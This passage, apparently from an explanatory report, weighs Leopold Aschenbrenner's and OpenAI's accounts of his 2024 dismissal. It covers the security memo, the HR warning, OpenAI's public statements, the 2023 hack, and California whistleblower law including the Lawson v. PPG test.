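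Aschenbrenner also said he had spoken to a few dozen former colleagues about the grounds for his dismissal and that all of them thought it was "insane". He was describing their reaction to his story, and the people he chose to talk to were likely to be sympathetic. thezvi read this as a stronger claim, that dozens of people had confirmed what OpenAI's norms were.

Aschenbrenner did not argue that OpenAI had to keep him. He said it would have been reasonable for the company to tell him that they disagreed, that it no longer trusted him to follow its line, and that they should part. This suggests that the leadership may have lost trust in him for several reasons, including the memo, and then treated the document more harshly than it would have treated the same document from someone it trusted. That explanation fits much of his account.

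### The equity he turned down

Aschenbrenner says that when he left, OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an agreement restricting what he could say. He refused, and told Patel that "freedom is priceless".

Aschenbrenner was just short of his "cliff", the date, commonly after a year, when a new employee first becomes entitled to any of the promised equity. He therefore had no vested equity to lose, unlike colleagues who risked losing theirs under OpenAI's exit agreements. He drew this distinction himself, saying it was "pretty rough" to make people sign such an agreement to keep vested equity, but that it might be different if the money was severance pay.

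thezvi doubted that the timing was a coincidence and suggested that OpenAI had fired him before the cliff in order to have something to offer for his silence. Aschenbrenner did not make that accusation. The date alone is weak evidence for it, since he had joined only in 2023 and a dismissal at almost any point in his time there would have come before the cliff.

His refusal to sign makes his account a little more credible, because he gave up a large sum to be free to tell it. But he was also about to publish long essays on AGI and start a firm based on his knowledge of the field, and a promise not to discuss OpenAI could have made both harder. When Patel suggested that an employee who had signed could not have given the interview, Aschenbrenner answered, "Quite possibly not. I don't know."

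## What has OpenAI said, and what has it left unsaid?

OpenAI has publicly answered Aschenbrenner's account in only a few sentences. It denies that his security concerns led to his departure, and it disagrees with much of what he has said about the company since. It is not known to have publicly identified the information he allegedly leaked, commented on the HR warning, or explained why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. None of its known public statements is about Izmailov.

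| Date | Speaker and audience | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Unknown speaker, to staff | It had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. When he and others asked for details, it named the brainstorming document. Only Aschenbrenner has described these statements. |
| April 2024 | Several news outlets asked for comment | No known public reply |
| About 5 June 2024 | Transformer asked for comment | No reply |
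| About 6 June 2024 | Unnamed spokesperson, to Business Insider | The concerns he raised, including with the board, were not the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims. |
| 4 July 2024 | Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, to The New York Times | The same denial and disagreement. In longer versions of the article, she added that OpenAI had told the board about the security incident before he joined. |

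### What did OpenAI say at first?

OpenAI reportedly gave its most detailed explanation in a message to staff. No copy of the message is public, so it is unclear who wrote it or whether it mentioned Izmailov.

If Aschenbrenner's recollection is right, staff learned what he had allegedly done but not why he was fired for it. He says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI's later public denial seems to contradict this. The company has not said whether anyone made the remark to him, or whether he misunderstood it.

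OpenAI made no known public comment in April. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* mentioned requests for comment to OpenAI and Microsoft but included no reply from either. It also described an OpenAI job advertisement for an "insider risk investigator", whose duties included analysing unusual activity and promoting "a secure culture". OpenAI had posted the advertisement by mid-January 2024 and later deleted it.

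The advertisement suggests that OpenAI was preparing to look harder for leaks almost three months before the dismissals became public. That fits a general crackdown, but it does not explain why investigators searched Aschenbrenner's files in particular.

### The June denial

Transformer asked OpenAI for comment after the interview with Patel came out and received no reply. But an unnamed spokesperson gave Business Insider a statement at about the same time. NDTV reported the spokesperson's denial that the issues Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were the reasons for his dismissal. Hindustan Times quoted only the more general part, "we disagree with many of the claims he has since made about our work". thezvi wrote more than a week after the interview that OpenAI had still not responded, and seems to have missed the statement.

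Mentioning the board makes OpenAI's denial stronger. Without it, OpenAI might have meant only that it did not object to Aschenbrenner's views on security, and it could still have objected to his taking them to the directors.

The denial still does not directly address the HR warning. OpenAI could say that it dismissed Aschenbrenner for sharing the brainstorming document and that the warning affected only the severity of the penalty. Both sides would then be telling the truth, but this reading of the denial is strained, because most people would say the warning contributed to his departure if he would have kept his job without it. The more natural reading is that OpenAI rejects his central claim, though it has never addressed that claim in detail.

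The disagreement with "many" of his claims is harder to interpret, because the spokesperson did not say which ones. The phrase "our work" may not cover how OpenAI treats its employees. Goldman wrote in her 2025 profile that the disagreement extended to the circumstances of his departure, but this was her paraphrase and does not appear in the published quotations.

### The July statement

OpenAI's next known statement came in a New York Times article about a hacker who broke into its internal messaging system in early 2023. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023* dates the article to 4 July 2024. The Times reported Aschenbrenner's view that his dismissal was politically motivated. Bourgeois replied that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised while he was there and that "this did not lead to his separation". She then repeated the disagreement OpenAI had expressed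 to Business Insider.

Her July statement is slightly less clear than the June denial, because the published quotation does not mention his going to the board. OpenAI probably had not changed its position in a month, but someone who saw only the July statement could wonder whether "this" meant his concerns or the way he had raised them.

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a syndicated copy of the article, leaves out a sentence of her reply that both CryptoSlate and Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* quote. In it, Bourgeois said the claims OpenAI disputed included Aschenbrenner's descriptions of its security, particularly of this incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

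This is OpenAI's most specific public reply to Aschenbrenner. It counters any impression that the directors learned about the break-in from him. It does not rebut the memo's argument that OpenAI's security was too weak, since a company can deal with one break-in and remain vulnerable to others. It also leaves open whether HR warned him and whether this was the incident he had in mind.

To show that OpenAI had handled the incident properly, Bourgeois mentioned that the company had told its board. If the directors needed to know about a security failure, it is harder to see why HR would warn an employee for giving them a memo about security. OpenAI may distinguish between executives reporting to the board and an employee going around them, but it has not publicly made that argument.

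Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, came closer to answering the memo itself. He told the Times the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". He also said OpenAI needed the best people and that this brought some risks. The Times noted that federal and California law prevents the company from barring people from jobs because of their nationality.

That legal constraint might help explain why, as Aschenbrenner recalls, someone in HR called his worries about Chinese espionage racist. HR could have read parts of the memo as casting suspicion on Chinese colleagues, but OpenAI has not offered this explanation.

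The omission from The Star's version is also a reason to be cautious about anything OpenAI appears to have left unsaid. Newspapers often print only part of a spokesperson's reply, so the company may have told reporters more than they published.

### Has OpenAI said anything since?

OpenAI has made no known new statement about the dismissals since July 2024. In October 2025, Goldman repeated OpenAI's denial, citing earlier news reports. Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*, published around the start of August 2026, said the company still disagreed with several of his claims but quoted nobody. Court filings or replies to Congress could contain a fuller explanation.

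Business Insider's *Meet the Gen Z AI whiz*, from July 2026, reported that OpenAI had said Aschenbrenner "improperly shared internal information with external researchers". It did not name a speaker, give a date or quote the company. The detail about external researchers matches Aschenbrenner's own account, which the writer may have used. The article is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI ever made this accusation publicly.

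In the available quotations, OpenAI's spokespeople never accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. They referred to his "separation" and denied one possible cause without giving another. The public learned of the accusation first from The Information's unnamed source and then from Aschenbrenner himself. Goldman described leaking as the official reason for his dismissal, which is probably correct, but the company's known public statements do not give that reason.

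### Why might OpenAI have said so little?

Employers rarely discuss individual dismissals, for good reasons. A company that publicly accuses someone of misconduct may face a defamation claim, and the reasons it gives can become evidence in a lawsuit over the dismissal. Colleagues who spoke to investigators may have expected confidentiality. In a leak case, the employer may also be unable to show that a document was sensitive without revealing its contents.

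Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, accepts part of this argument. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, his October 2026 commentary on later dismissals, he wrote that even an employer with a good case would find it hard to explain itself, for legal, ethical and practical reasons.

OpenAI's two main positions are also compatible. OpenAI may have valued Aschenbrenner's advice and dismissed him for sharing a document, in which case its short denial would be accurate. An employee can be right about weak security and still break confidentiality rules by sending company plans to outsiders. If employers never disciplined known critics for real breaches, employees who expected trouble could protect themselves by complaining first.

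The HR warning is the main problem for this defence. If Aschenbrenner's account of it is correct, OpenAI punished him for how he raised a concern that it later said it appreciated.

Aschenbrenner's response to OpenAI's explanation may also have discouraged the company from being more open. By his account, OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and he repeated it on a popular podcast. Zvi argued that this made OpenAI look worse and might have influenced how it handled its 2026 dismissals. The three researchers dismissed that year said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal.

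OpenAI has a stronger case for staying silent about Izmailov than about Aschenbrenner. Izmailov has not discussed the accusation publicly, and any explanation from OpenAI would draw more attention to it. Aschenbrenner has already spoken publicly about the brainstorming document, the investigation and the HR warning. OpenAI could say whether that warning existed and whether it affected the penalty without revealing anything from the document. Doing so would still carry some legal risk, though this should shrink as the deadlines for lawsuits pass.

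OpenAI sometimes says more than a brief denial. In October 2026, it publicly defended the later dismissals, saying they resulted from violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

### What does silence cost an employer with good reasons?

If OpenAI had sound reasons for dismissing Aschenbrenner, its silence has made them harder to believe. He has given the only detailed account, so journalists and commentators rely on it even when they recognise his interest in the dispute. In June 2024, thezvi reminded readers that they had heard only one side and that parts of the story might be missing or inaccurate. By October 2026, he was writing that Aschenbrenner "credibly claims" OpenAI had fired him on a pretext. OpenAI is not known to have published any evidence in the meantime that might explain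 the change.

Zvi also cited the 2024 case as a reason to doubt OpenAI's explanation of the new dismissals. He quoted Girish Sastry, a former employee, who complained that the company "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. Zvi chose which reactions to include, so his commentary is a poor guide to general opinion. But it shows how an employer that leaves one dispute unanswered can lose credibility in the next.

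People who know the company can also judge it unfavourably. Mint reported that Aaronson, Aschenbrenner's former colleague, thought the leadership had probably overreacted. He may not have seen the company's evidence, and if it would have changed his mind, OpenAI lost the support of a well-informed observer by keeping it private.

Silence can also make employees more cautious than the company wants. A researcher who heard about the dismissal could not tell from OpenAI's public statements what Aschenbrenner's mistake had been. It might have been the line about AGI planning, his failure to get approval, his answers to investigators, or some combination. The safest response would be to stop showing drafts to outsiders and to avoid taking concerns to the board. OpenAI would then lose useful criticism, even if it had never meant to discourage it.

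There is no good measure of whether this happened after the 2024 dismissals. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers dismissed in 2026, said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He was in dispute with OpenAI and was reporting what others had said, but such fear would be a reasonable response to unclear rules.

Zvi pointed out that OpenAI would express support for open discussion whether or not it meant it. He argued that employees need signals that are hard to fake, such as seeing outspoken colleagues keep their jobs and do well. Bourgeois's remark that OpenAI appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns is likewise weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed him, because a company that had retaliated against him would probably have said much the same.

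OpenAI could have given a better answer without publishing Aschenbrenner's personnel file, by asking an outside lawyer to examine whether the HR warning affected the decision to dismiss him and releasing only the conclusion. It did something similar in March 2024, when it published a summary of WilmerHale's findings about Altman's removal. Sceptics would have questioned a review that OpenAI commissioned and paid for, but its staff would at least have had an answer on the point Aschenbrenner disputes.

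## Which parts of the two accounts can be checked?

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he took security concerns to the board and later lost his job, but they disagree about whether his complaint led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot see how the managers reached their decision. They can check some surrounding facts against other evidence, such as the date of the security incident, what OpenAI had already published about its plans, and what it let staff share outside the company.

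### One security incident or two?

The hack that The New York Times reported in July 2024 took place in early 2023. In The Star's copy of the article, two people familiar with the break-in said the hacker had taken details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. Executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023, and they told the board that month too, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* and Tom's Hardware.

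The executives did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They knew of no link between the hacker and a foreign government, and thought the hacker was acting privately. The company did not inform the FBI. But some employees worried that China could steal the technology.

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach" and that he had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Most readers would conclude that the hack was the incident he had described to Patel, though he gave Patel a different order of events. He said he wrote the memo a few weeks before a "major security incident" and that the incident made him take the memo to directors.

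Aschenbrenner probably joined OpenAI after the hack, in which case it can't fit the order of events he describes. OpenAI says it dealt with the hack and told the board about it before he arrived. The timing of his equity supports this, since he says OpenAI fired him just before his equity cliff. If the cliff came after the usual one year, he started no earlier than about April 2023, when executives told the staff about the hack.

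So either Aschenbrenner has the order of events wrong or he meant a second incident, which has never become public. The latter seems more likely. He says the leadership already had his memo when something went badly wrong, and because that order is his whole reason for going to the board, he is less likely to have confused it than a date.

The footnote in Patel's transcript is weak evidence for the same conclusion. According to the footnote, which is undated, an unidentified item once linked at this point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. If the link was there when the transcript came out in early June 2024, it must have led to something other than the Times article, which appeared a month later. If someone added it later, it may have led to coverage of the hack, and the footnote would then rule the hack out.

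The Times's wording is also consistent with two incidents. A memo that reached the board in autumn 2023 would still have come after a break-in early that year. Only the remark about the podcast would be wrong, and the Times could easily have made that connection by mistake.

Later articles tied the memo more closely to the hack. The Times had reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo after the hack, but Fortune (2024) wrote the next day that the hack led him to send it. Tom's Hardware introduced him right after saying that not everyone was happy with the decision to keep the hack from the public. The Star's copy of the Times article includes no objection from him to that decision.

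If there were two incidents, Bourgeois's reply to Aschenbrenner was about the wrong one. Her statement that the board had known before he joined may be true of the hack, but it has no bearing on a later incident. OpenAI would also have had two serious security failures within about a year, the second shortly after Aschenbrenner had warned the leadership in writing. That would make his decision to go to the directors easier to defend and the HR warning harder to defend, but it would not prove that the company punished him for warning its leadership.

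If there was only one incident, Aschenbrenner is wrong about something important, because the directors already knew about the hack and it cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote an internal memo. HR could still have warned him as he describes, but there would be more reason to doubt his memory of other conversations.

The date of the memo also matters because it would help show whether Aschenbrenner had already received the HR warning when he shared the brainstorming document, which he wrote in about September 2023. If he had, he took a risk that he should have recognised. If the warning came later, he had a clean record then, and OpenAI treated the sharing as a second offence only because it found out about it second. Neither side is known to have said which came first.

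### Was the 2027–2028 date already public?

Aschenbrenner defended the line about AGI by 2027–2028 by saying that the Superalignment team's four-year plan, which ran to mid-2027, had already made that timeline public. The team's announcement also said that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade.

Anyone who read the announcement could tell that OpenAI's safety researchers thought they might need an answer by about 2027, although a deadline for solving a problem is different from a forecast of when the problem will arrive. The date alone would hardly have surprised three researchers in the field.

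OpenAI has a better argument, that outsiders can learn more from an internal plan than from a public prediction. The head of an AI company has reasons to predict AGI soon even if he doesn't believe it, because such predictions attract investors and staff. A plan based on that date would show that the company was acting on the prediction, which could help a competitor decide how many chips to order. On this view, the plan was still not public, even though the four-year goal had made the date unsurprising.

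This argument works only if the line described OpenAI's plans, but the line may have been Aschenbrenner's own forecast. One former employee told Goldman that he gave a talk at a company-wide meeting, previewing themes he later published in his essays on AGI. A specialist in AI governance told her that those essays repackaged what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". If the line was a forecast of that kind, many people at rival companies already held the same opinion, and sharing it could not have done OpenAI much harm.

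Two sympathetic summaries, by Transformer and thezvi, made the line sound more innocent than Aschenbrenner did. Both mentioned the part about AGI by 2027–2028 and treated the date as public, but left out the words about not setting timelines for preparedness, which his defence does not cover. thezvi called the date the "official public mission" of the Superalignment team, which confuses a goal of solving alignment with an expectation that AGI would arrive. Transformer credited the four-year goal to a "Preparedness document", but it came from the Superalignment announcement.

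OpenAI could reasonably have regarded the whole line as confidential. But it seems unlikely that three outside researchers could have done serious damage by reading it, and the company is not known to have claimed any.

### Did OpenAI's researchers normally share drafts?

Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI's researchers sent safety ideas to outsiders all the time. The best evidence would be examples of colleagues who had shared similar documents without special permission and kept their jobs.

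In a June 2024 post that thezvi quoted, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described part of the company's norms while criticising an open letter. In the letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, asked for more freedom to warn about the risks of AI. Achiam replied that people had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with the support of the companies' leaders, and that there was "just one red line", against breaking trust by sharing confidential information.

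Achiam was defending the company's practice, so he had a reason to describe it as generous. But he was not discussing Aschenbrenner, and his description helps Aschenbrenner on one point. If employees were free to discuss AGI in general terms, OpenAI had little reason to object to Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI would become a government project.

The post supports Aschenbrenner less on the brainstorming document because, by his account, OpenAI says it contained confidential information. The passages thezvi quoted are also about public debate, not unpublished drafts, where it is harder to tell a general idea from a company plan.

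The open letter's signers described stricter rules, writing that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. thezvi also doubted Achiam's single red line, and asked how much an OpenAI employee could say before management or Altman got angry.

Achiam and the signatories may both have been right. Many companies have contracts that forbid much more than managers enforce. If OpenAI was one of them, Aschenbrenner could have broken a written rule while doing what his colleagues did. That would support his complaint about unequal treatment but not his claim that the document was harmless.

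The three recipients would know whether other people at OpenAI had sent them similar drafts, and whether those drafts seemed to have gone through any approval. Nobody has publicly named the recipients.

### What do former colleagues add?

Goldman spoke to more than a dozen people for her 2025 profile, including friends, former colleagues and investors. Many both admired Aschenbrenner and were wary of him, calling him "scarily smart" but also "brash". Some remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant. The OpenAI researcher who was alarmed by his willingness to anger senior people also said he was never afraid to be "astringent at meetings".

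These recollections match Aschenbrenner's admission that he had not always been diplomatic. They make it more plausible that some managers wanted him gone, but he does not say that OpenAI gave his manner as a reason for firing him.

The alleged remark to Alexandr Wang about OpenAI's chips, which both men deny, is more serious. One person told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had said the number "just straight out in the open". Aschenbrenner's representative said he often discusses AI trends using public information. The witnesses could have mistaken an estimate based on public information for an inside figure, though the representative did not offer this explanation.

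Aschenbrenner spent only one winter at OpenAI, so the holiday party was probably at the end of 2023, a few months before his dismissal. Shocked colleagues could have reported the remark. But Goldman wrote that the remark was unrelated to the dismissal, and Aschenbrenner did not mention it when he listed the company's accusations. If the story is true, he was less careful with secrets than he claims, but it would not justify a dismissal that OpenAI based on something else.

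Some former colleagues also suspected that Aschenbrenner had begun preparing his essays and investment firm while still at OpenAI, because he launched both within two months of leaving. If he had, OpenAI could have had good reason to distrust him. But Goldman reported this only as speculation, and there is no sign that OpenAI raised it with him.

She interviewed people after Aschenbrenner had become rich and controversial. A former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people who were worried about AI risk now disliked him because they thought he had "sold out". This could have affected the interviewees' memories, and because many of them were anonymous, readers can't tell which ones had a grievance.

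Kokotajlo, another former colleague, wrote in June 2024 that when he left, OpenAI had asked him to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He understood that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. His statement, which thezvi reprinted, also referred to documents and emails that the news site Vox had published. Aschenbrenner had no vested equity, so his terms were different. But Kokotajlo's experience shows that OpenAI was using equity to obtain such promises that spring, which makes Aschenbrenner's story of the offer he refused more believable.

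### Which explanation fits best?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner only for the leak and would have fired anyone else who did the same. If so, OpenAI should also have fired other employees once it learned they had shared similar documents, and nobody should have mentioned the memo when dismissing him. OpenAI's public denial fits this explanation. Izmailov's dismissal might fit it too, but too little is known about his case.

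Aschenbrenner is the only source for the evidence against this explanation, which consists of what he says OpenAI told him about the memo and the questions he says the lawyer asked about loyalty and the board crisis. The parts of his story that others have confirmed give little reason to look for a cause beyond the leak.

At the other extreme, OpenAI may have fired Aschenbrenner for his memo to the board and used the leak as a pretext. If so, one would expect the company to have acted soon after he went to the board, and to have had little to accuse him of. But by his own account, HR warned him and OpenAI kept him on, and he admits sending out the document he was accused of leaking. Managers could have waited for an excuse to retaliate, but nothing public shows that they did, and Aschenbrenner does not claim that the memo was the only cause.

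A third possibility is that the leak triggered the dismissal and the HR warning raised the penalty. If so, OpenAI would only have warned a colleague with a clean record for sharing the same document. Whoever dismissed Aschenbrenner would also have mentioned the earlier warning, and he says they did. This explanation fits the delay after the memo and the fact that the document was real. However, it is essentially his own account, so its agreement with what he says doesn't independently confirm it.

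This is also the explanation that could make both sides' statements literally true. OpenAI may have fired Aschenbrenner over the brainstorming document, but would not have done so without the earlier HR warning. Similarly, a driver who already has penalty points can lose his licence for speeding when another driver would only be fined.

Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI treats Aschenbrenner's concerns as separate from the warning he received for taking them to the board. Even then, his looser statement that the memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal is hard to reconcile with the company's June denial, which covered the concerns he had raised with the board. OpenAI's statements would also be misleading, because they leave out the part of the decision people most want to know about.

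Finally, OpenAI may have acted out of a general distrust that grew after November 2023. Managers who no longer trusted people they associated with Sutskever or the old board might have questioned them about their loyalty and punished small breaches severely. The lawyer's questions, as Aschenbrenner remembers them, fit this explanation very well. The timing fits too, since Woo and Palazzolo described the dismissals as among the first staffing changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat.

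If distrust was the cause, other people who refused to sign the letter supporting Altman should have suffered too. The evidence for that is poor. Patel suggested that only about eight people had refused, and Aschenbrenner replied that there were not many. He thought the two most senior were Leike and "Andrej", presumably Andrej Karpathy, both of whom had since left. Transformer wrote that many of those who did not sign had left, but it gave no number, and a few departures would be a large share of such a small group. Sutskever also left, although he had signed. As thezvi accepted, people who disagreed with OpenAI's direction may have chosen to leave.

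Aschenbrenner's promotion may not be evidence that OpenAI's leadership trusted him after the November crisis, because it may have happened before then. He recalled that Sutskever had supported the promotion, and Sutskever reportedly never came back to work at OpenAI after the crisis.

The explanations based on the warning and on distrust could also both be true. Distrust could explain why a lawyer asked Aschenbrenner about loyalty and why investigators read all his files, while the earlier warning gave managers a formal reason to dismiss him once they found the document. This combination fits the record best if he remembers the investigation and dismissal accurately, but it is much weaker if he doesn't.

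General evidence about Altman's leadership would add only a little. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, covered a collection of concerns about his leadership and safety failures at the company. These may make it more plausible that the leadership distrusted its critics, but showing that distrust caused this dismissal would require evidence about the people who decided it.

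### How have commentators judged the case?

thezvi reached a harsh conclusion but made it conditional. If Aschenbrenner's statements were "true and complete", he wrote, the leaking claim was "at best a pretext". He also argued that if this document was the worst thing OpenAI could find in all of Aschenbrenner's communications, he had been far more responsible than the typical employee of an AI developer. That is a fair point, but it assumes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner about everything it found, and that he repeated all of it to Patel.

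His summary also departs from the interview in ways that make OpenAI look worse. He wrote that the company did not respond to the security memo, but Aschenbrenner said the leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. He began his list of events with the refusal to sign the letter, although Aschenbrenner did not say whether that came before the memo. This order makes the later events look like punishment for disloyalty to Altman. If Aschenbrenner gave the memo to the directors before November, he had already received the HR warning when he refused to sign.

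thezvi also thought it "highly plausible" that the dismissal was a major reason why Leike and Sutskever left. He gave no direct evidence for this, and Leike's public explanation was about safety priorities and computing power.

Kevin Townsend was less cautious in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, writing that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner ostensibly for leaking but "more likely because of the memo". He relied entirely on the Times's reporting and the interview with Patel. He quoted Aschenbrenner's description of the brainstorming document but did not mention the HR warning, which links the memo to the dismissal. He also assumed that the 2023 hack had prompted Aschenbrenner's concerns, which is doubtful.

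These judgements should not count as separate confirmations, because they all depend on the same interview. Aaronson's view that the leadership had probably overreacted deserves a little more weight, because he knew Aschenbrenner and had worked at OpenAI.

### Which documents would settle the dispute?

OpenAI probably holds most of the documents that could decide between these explanations.

| Document | What it could show |
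|---|---|
| The HR warning | Whether HR objected to the memo's content or to its recipients, whether it threatened dismissal, and whether it came before Aschenbrenner shared the brainstorming document |
| A dismissal letter, or notes of the meeting | Whether anyone told him that the earlier warning made the difference |
| The record that opened the investigation | Whether investigators began with a suspected leak or with Aschenbrenner |
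| The external copy of the brainstorming document, with its sharing history | What the disputed line said, whose view it was, and who received it |
| The confidentiality rules of autumn 2023 | Whether he needed approval to share a draft |
| Decisions in similar cases, including Izmailov's | Whether employees with clean records lost their jobs for comparable leaks |
| The security memo and OpenAI's list of security incidents | Whether there was a second incident, and when the memo was written |

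Notes of the dismissal meeting would be the most direct evidence, because Aschenbrenner's claim depends on what someone told him there. If the notes confirmed that OpenAI would otherwise only have warned him, the leak alone would not explain the dismissal. If they did not mention the earlier warning, his account would be weaker but not refuted, since the note-taker might have left out an awkward remark.

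OpenAI's decisions in similar cases would be better evidence of motive than any written reason, because managers can write down a proper reason and act on another. They would find it harder to explain the dismissals if colleagues who had shared similar drafts received only warnings. Those colleagues' documents would need to have been about equally sensitive, and there may have been very few such cases.

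The directors who received Aschenbrenner's security memo could say, without any documents, when they received it, which incident prompted it, and whether they pressed the leadership about security afterwards. If he gave it to them before 17 November 2023, they belonged to the board that removed Altman. Most members of that board have since left it and would not risk a seat by speaking.

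## Did law or company policy protect what he did, and would they now?

Even if Aschenbrenner's account is entirely accurate, his dismissal could have been lawful. California law in April 2024 protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law to certain people. He gave the security memo to directors, who were probably among those people, but weak security was not clearly illegal. He also sent the brainstorming document to outside researchers, and the law did not protect reports to them.

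California has since passed a law that would give someone who wrote such a memo a better chance of legal protection, but it would not help someone who sent a similar document to outsiders. Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI is known to have taken the dispute to court, so how these rules apply to him must be inferred from their text and his own account of events.

### What did California law protect in April 2024?

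OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California law almost certainly governed Aschenbrenner's employment. Employment there is normally "at will", which means that unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer can dismiss someone at any time without a good reason. A dismissal can be lawful even if it is harsh or based on a mistake. To win in court, the employee usually has to show that the employer acted for a reason the law forbids.

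Retaliation against whistleblowers is one of those forbidden reasons, under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. The version in force when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), which took effect in January 2024. It protects an employee who discloses information to any of these recipients:

- a government or law enforcement agency
- a person with authority over the employee
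- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem
- a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. His belief can be wrong as long as it was reasonable. An employer may not punish him because it thinks he might make such a report, and it may not have a rule that prevents such reports.

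The section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that a company takes steps to keep secret.

Senate Bill 497 also requires courts, in some cases, to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act, unless the employer proves otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) explained that this presumption belongs to section 98.6 and the state's equal-pay law. It is not in section 1102.5, but section 98.6 refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so a lawyer could argue that whistleblowers can use the presumption too.

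That argument would probably not have helped Aschenbrenner. He dates the memo to 2023, so he probably gave it to the directors more than 90 days before his dismissal in April. HR warned him within days of his going to the board, but probably before the presumption took effect.

### What if OpenAI had more than one reason?

Employers often have several reasons for a dismissal, and section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets out what each side must prove when a whistleblower claims retaliation. Some California courts did not apply the section for years, until the state's Supreme Court ruled in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022) that they must.

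Wallen Lawson worked for PPG, a paint manufacturer. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the shop would have to sell it cheaply and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance.

A federal trial judge decided the case under an older test, McDonnell Douglas. Under that test, the employee first presents a basic case of retaliation, the employer then gives a legitimate reason, and the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext. Lawson could not prove pretext, and he lost. The federal appeals court then asked California's Supreme Court whether the judge had used the right test.

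In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that judges should follow section 1102.6. Under that section, the employee must show that retaliation for a protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons, but it must do so with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the employee's.

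Kruger quoted an earlier federal decision that defined a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". It therefore does not have to be the main factor, and an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was genuine.

The section 1102.6 test suits Aschenbrenner's account much better than the older test does. He admits sending out the brainstorming document and does not claim that OpenAI invented the leak, so he would have struggled to prove pretext under the older test. Under section 1102.6, he could accept that the leak was one reason for his dismissal and argue that the memo was another.

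Aschenbrenner's best evidence would be the remark he recalls, that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the HR warning over the memo. If a court believed him, the remark would show that the memo affected the outcome and make it hard for OpenAI to prove that it would have fired him without the memo.

OpenAI might reply that it relied on the warning Aschenbrenner received for going around his managers, not on his opinions about security. That reply would be weak if giving the memo to directors was a protected report, because the warning would then be retaliation too. Evidence that OpenAI had dismissed employees with clean records for comparable leaks would be a better defence.

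If the memo was not a protected report, section 1102.5 would give him no remedy, even if OpenAI treated him badly for criticizing the company. OpenAI would have been free to hold the memo against him, and the remark would show only that it had two lawful reasons for firing him.

### Was the security memo a protected report?

The recipients Aschenbrenner chose probably qualify under the law. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, so they can reasonably be seen as having authority over its employees. OpenAI could argue that directors have authority only when they act together as a board, and that a single director cannot give an employee orders.

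That argument would be hard to make about Sutskever, who was a director and one of the two leaders of Aschenbrenner's team. Aschenbrenner did not name the directors who received the memo. Before he went to the board, he had shown the memo to members of the leadership, who were probably acceptable recipients too.

The trade-secret exception was probably not a serious obstacle. A memo about weak security could well contain trade secrets, but a company's directors are normally entitled to know them.

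The memo's content is the bigger obstacle to legal protection, because in 2023 no general law required an AI developer to protect its model weights or algorithmic secrets from foreign spies. A company does not usually commit a crime by guarding its own property badly. Laws on personal data do require security measures, but Aschenbrenner describes a memo about weights and methods, not customers' details.

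He might have been able to connect weak security to a violation of the law. For example, if OpenAI had told investors that its security was strong while knowing it was weak, the memo could have pointed to fraud. He might also have argued that the nonprofit was neglecting its legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose. Both arguments would need facts that are not public, and nothing he has said about the memo suggests he thought OpenAI was breaking the law.

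The rule against punishing someone for a report he might make also requires that the information he might disclose point to a violation. Aschenbrenner could claim that OpenAI was afraid he would go to an agency, since he says a lawyer asked for his views on government involvement in AGI, but he would still have to meet that requirement.

The memo was therefore probably not protected, and the HR warning was probably lawful, even if unwise. This conclusion could change if the memo became public, because a single passage about a broken legal duty might be enough to protect it.

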